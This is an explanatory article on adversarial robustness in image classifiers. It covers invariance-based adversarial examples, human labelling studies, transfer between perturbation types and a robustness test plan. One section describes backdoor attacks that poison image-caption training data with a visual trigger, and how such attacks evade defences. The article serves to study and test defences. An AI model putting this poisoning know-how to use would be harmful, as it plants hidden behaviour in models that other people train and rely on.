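To build examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class. They allowed the program to rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, and shear or resize it, because these changes should preserve its label. They then used two methods to move the test digit towards the match:

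- To change few pixels, the program grouped the large differences between the two digits into regions and tried different combinations of regions. A generative model, trained to judge how plausible a digit looks, chose among the results. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.
- To limit the change to each pixel, the program blended the test digit towards its match, moving no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

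One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label. Of the automated examples, 55 of the 100 with few changed pixels succeeded, as did 21 of 100 at a budget of 0.3 and 37 of 100 at 0.4. The hand-made examples succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the automated search missed many possible label changes.

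### How often classifiers followed the new label

The table gives the percentage of successful automated examples that each classifier labelled the same way people did. An asterisk marks changes outside the budget that the defence is claimed to withstand.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| L0-Sparse | 38 | 19* | 27* |
| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
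| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, 0.3 per pixel | 56* | 0 | 16* |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean length 2 | 27* | 5* | 19* |

L0-Sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels. ABS and Binary-ABS classify a digit by how well a generative model of each class can reproduce it. In all three columns, every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

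The samples are small. The 51% for the undefended classifier at 0.4 corresponds to about 19 of 37 images, and the 8% for Binary-ABS to about 3. That gap is too large to be chance, but the defences often differ from each other by only a few images. The classifiers also differ in architecture, and the entries with asterisks do not contradict any defence's claim.

A more controlled experiment used one architecture, trained with per-pixel budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Unlike the robustness, the unwanted invariance also extended beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance-based examples of that size.

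A mathematical guarantee does not prevent the problem. One defence had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Across all 100 automated examples within that limit, including the unsuccessful ones, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

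These agreement rates almost equal the share of examples that people still gave the original label, which was 63 of the 100 automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The classifier apparently missed almost all of the label changes. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label, which is wrong for many of these digits.

### How an overly robust classifier can score well

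It may seem odd that a classifier can ignore the true label and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small model. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first two features of an input are

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}z&\text{with probability }\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac1k\big)\\-z&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The true label is the sign of $x_1$. Another $d$ features each contain a weak, noisy signal about $z$. The number $k$ controls how closely $x_2$ follows the label. If $k=100$, as it might in the wider world, $x_2$ matches the label 50.5% of the time. People who assemble a dataset tend to leave out unusual cases, which strengthens such accidental links. If this lowers $k$ to 1.1, $x_2$ matches the label 95.5% of the time.

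A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is right about 95% of the time on the tidied dataset, leaving aside a small share of mislabelled data that the model also allows for. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99 cannot flip the sign of $x_2$, which is 1 or −1, so the measured robust accuracy at that budget is still about 95%.

However, any change of more than 1/2 to $x_1$ can reverse the true label. Suppose an input has $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$. Subtracting 0.6 from $x_1$ gives −0.1, which makes the true label negative, but the classifier still predicts positive. Within the budget of 0.99, an attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature like $x_2$ overly robust, because it predicts the label in the dataset but stays the same when the true label changes.

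A classifier trained for the highest ordinary accuracy has the opposite weakness because it also uses the $d$ weak signals. An attacker can overturn their combined effect by changing each signal by an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt d$.

MNIST contains at least one overly robust feature. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, though it probably would not be for handwriting in general. Since most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, changing pixels by 0.4 moves few of them across that threshold.

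### Training against both failures

One remedy in this model is to vary $x_2$ at random in training, so that a classifier can no longer rely on it. For digits, small rotations and shifts play a similar role because they do not affect the label. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an adversary first rotated and shifted and then altered within a pixel budget. On the invariance-based examples, these networks matched human labels more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts. High measured robustness at large budgets was also harder to reach with this training, as one would hope if that robustness partly came from ignoring the true label. But networks trained with large pixel budgets still matched human labels less often than an undefended network did.

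Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, instead added invariance-based examples to the training data. They asked ten people to label 500 automatically generated examples and tested on 100 hand-made ones. The table gives MNIST accuracy in per cent. PGD has a budget of 0.3, and in the last column an answer is correct if it matches the label people gave.

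| Training | Clean | PGD | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based examples | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both kinds together gave a better balance than training on one after the other, but it still scored 10 points lower than adversarial training under PGD and 9 points lower than ordinary training on invariance-based examples.

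Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the ordinary network with labels assigned by the program that made the examples, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%. This fits the original human study, in which most of the automatically generated examples within a per-pixel limit had not convincingly become another digit.

### Internal representations give a different picture

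Adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect inside the network. Engstrom and colleagues found that robust networks rarely give two images of different classes nearly the same internal representation, whereas ordinary networks often do. Tramèr and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because they tested final answers under small changes to the image, while Engstrom and colleagues studied representations and allowed changes of any size.

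Experiments with people partly support the finding. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations at one layer matched those of a natural photograph. All later layers then matched too, so the network gave both images the same answer. People were asked to assign the generated images to one of 16 categories. For ten image networks, they could recognise images matched at early layers. Many of the images matched at the last layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on images from those layers.

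Some changes to training and architecture made the matched images easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural photographs. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so cross-entropy can't be the only cause of excessive invariance. Replacing cross-entropy with a contrastive loss is not enough to prevent it.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the layer tested, so a test at one layer can miss a mismatch with human perception at another. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that kept a class score high while differing as much as possible from a reference image at a chosen layer. They tested a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and asked 25 people to classify the images. When the search maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the adversarially trained network's images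 more easily than the standard network's. When it maximised the difference in deeper layers, the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank.

### Natural images

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. They expected the same trade-off to appear on other datasets as robustness improved. They cite evidence that changes of 25/255 per colour value can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, although some defences aim to withstand changes of 32/255.

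Attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 already change the correct label of some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that led RobustBench with 73.7% accuracy, then examined the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

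By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters gave the same new answer. The benchmark counted the network's answers as errors even though the true label had changed. Leaving out all 727 images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

That correction addresses only half of the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues did not examine the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified "correctly", which would include any invariance-based examples. AutoAttack is also unlikely to produce many of these, because it searches for image changes that alter the network's answer. Only three people, all from the research team, judged the images, so the number of invalid images is a rough estimate.

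In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used images further from ordinary photographs to test four ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained at 4/255, in pairs. For each pair, they searched an image generator's input space for pictures that one classifier confidently labelled as class $A$ and the other as class $B$. They showed each of the 1,008 resulting pictures to ten of 60 participants, who had to choose between $A$ and $B$.

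Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to target it. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The average over all four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two in a pair always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each human answer. The scores are still informative because no classifier scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues show by simulation that a classifier with human-like boundaries would have reached about 86%.

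A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more with participants.

The study included no ordinary classifier for comparison, so it does not show that adversarial training moved these boundaries away from human ones. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with the robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The study's pictures also lie outside any perturbation budget. Its results show that robustness within a budget is little evidence of boundary integrity further out, but the best evidence that training causes excessive invariance still comes from MNIST.

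### Robustness that does not carry over

Failures can also move from one kind of perturbation to another. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, an MNIST network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel had 92% accuracy under that attack but 0% when an attacker could change 25 pixels by any amount. A second network, trained against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 2, had 40% accuracy under the 25-pixel attack and 1% under the per-pixel attack.

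The sets of permitted changes overlap, but neither contains the other. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.3 can produce a change of Euclidean length up to $0.3\times28=8.4$. Changing 25 pixels completely gives a length of at most 5, but each of those pixels moves by far more than 0.3. Training on one set therefore leaves much of the other uncovered.

The undefended network already scored 0% under both attacks, so these figures show that robustness failed to carry over, not that training reduced it. A test can detect a loss only if the undefended network starts with some robustness. It did in Engstrom and colleagues' spatial tests on MNIST, where adversarial training on pixel changes made the network less robust to rotations and shifts. Conversely, built-in shift invariance can shrink the pixel-space margin. The trade-off is not universal, since alignment with a diffusion model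 improved robustness under both per-pixel and Euclidean budgets.

### Poisoned training pairs

An attacker may also tamper with the training data. Image-text contrastive learning relies on accurate captions, and a dataset collected from the web includes material from pages that strangers can edit.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training images with a small visual pattern, called a trigger, and pairs them with captions about a class they choose. Contrastive training then makes the encoder place any image with the trigger near that class. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) report in their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, that a very small share of poisoned data can be enough. The encoder behaves normally on clean images, and classifiers that other people train on it can inherit the backdoor.

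Tests with a perturbation budget can easily miss a backdoor. A visible sticker that triggers it changes a few pixels by much more than 8/255, and an attack that starts from clean images won't necessarily find the sticker's pattern. Making the encoder robust afterwards may not remove the backdoor. FARE's loss, for example, has no term that would remove one already in the original encoder.

Defenders can filter the training pairs, look for unusual representations, use augmentations that disrupt triggers, or try to make the trained encoder unlearn the association. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe most existing defences as heuristic and often ineffective against an attacker who adapts to them.

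### A test plan

1. Check the budget before training. Take a random sample of images, move each one as far as the budget allows towards its nearest neighbour in another class, and ask people what the results show. Include some edits by hand, since these changed far more labels than the automated search on MNIST. If people often choose a new label, reduce the budget or exclude those images.

2. Relabel a random sample of attacked images from the final test, including those that the classifier got "right". Use several people from outside the project, hide the classifier's answer from them, and let them say that an image shows no class. Report accuracy against both the original and the new labels.

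3. Measure how often the classifier follows a real change of label. Use only images on which people agree about the new class, and run an undefended network with the same architecture on the same images. With 37 images, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 400 images, it is about 5. For a language model, the corresponding check is to include harmless requests that look harmful, which would reveal over-refusal.

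4. Look for collisions inside the encoder. Start from an image of one class and alter it until its representation matches that of an image from another class, then ask people to label the result. Repeat this at an early, a middle and a late layer, with and without the robust training.

5. Test changes that training did not cover. Measure accuracy before and after robust training under a per-pixel budget, a Euclidean budget, changes to a few pixels, a grid of rotations and shifts, and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Give all the results, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them.

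6. For an encoder trained on web data, record where each image-caption pair came from. Add a known trigger to a small share of a copy of the dataset, train a small encoder on it, and check whether the planned filters find the poisoned pairs. If they miss a trigger that the tester planted, they give little reason to trust the real dataset. If they find it, a better-hidden one may still get through.
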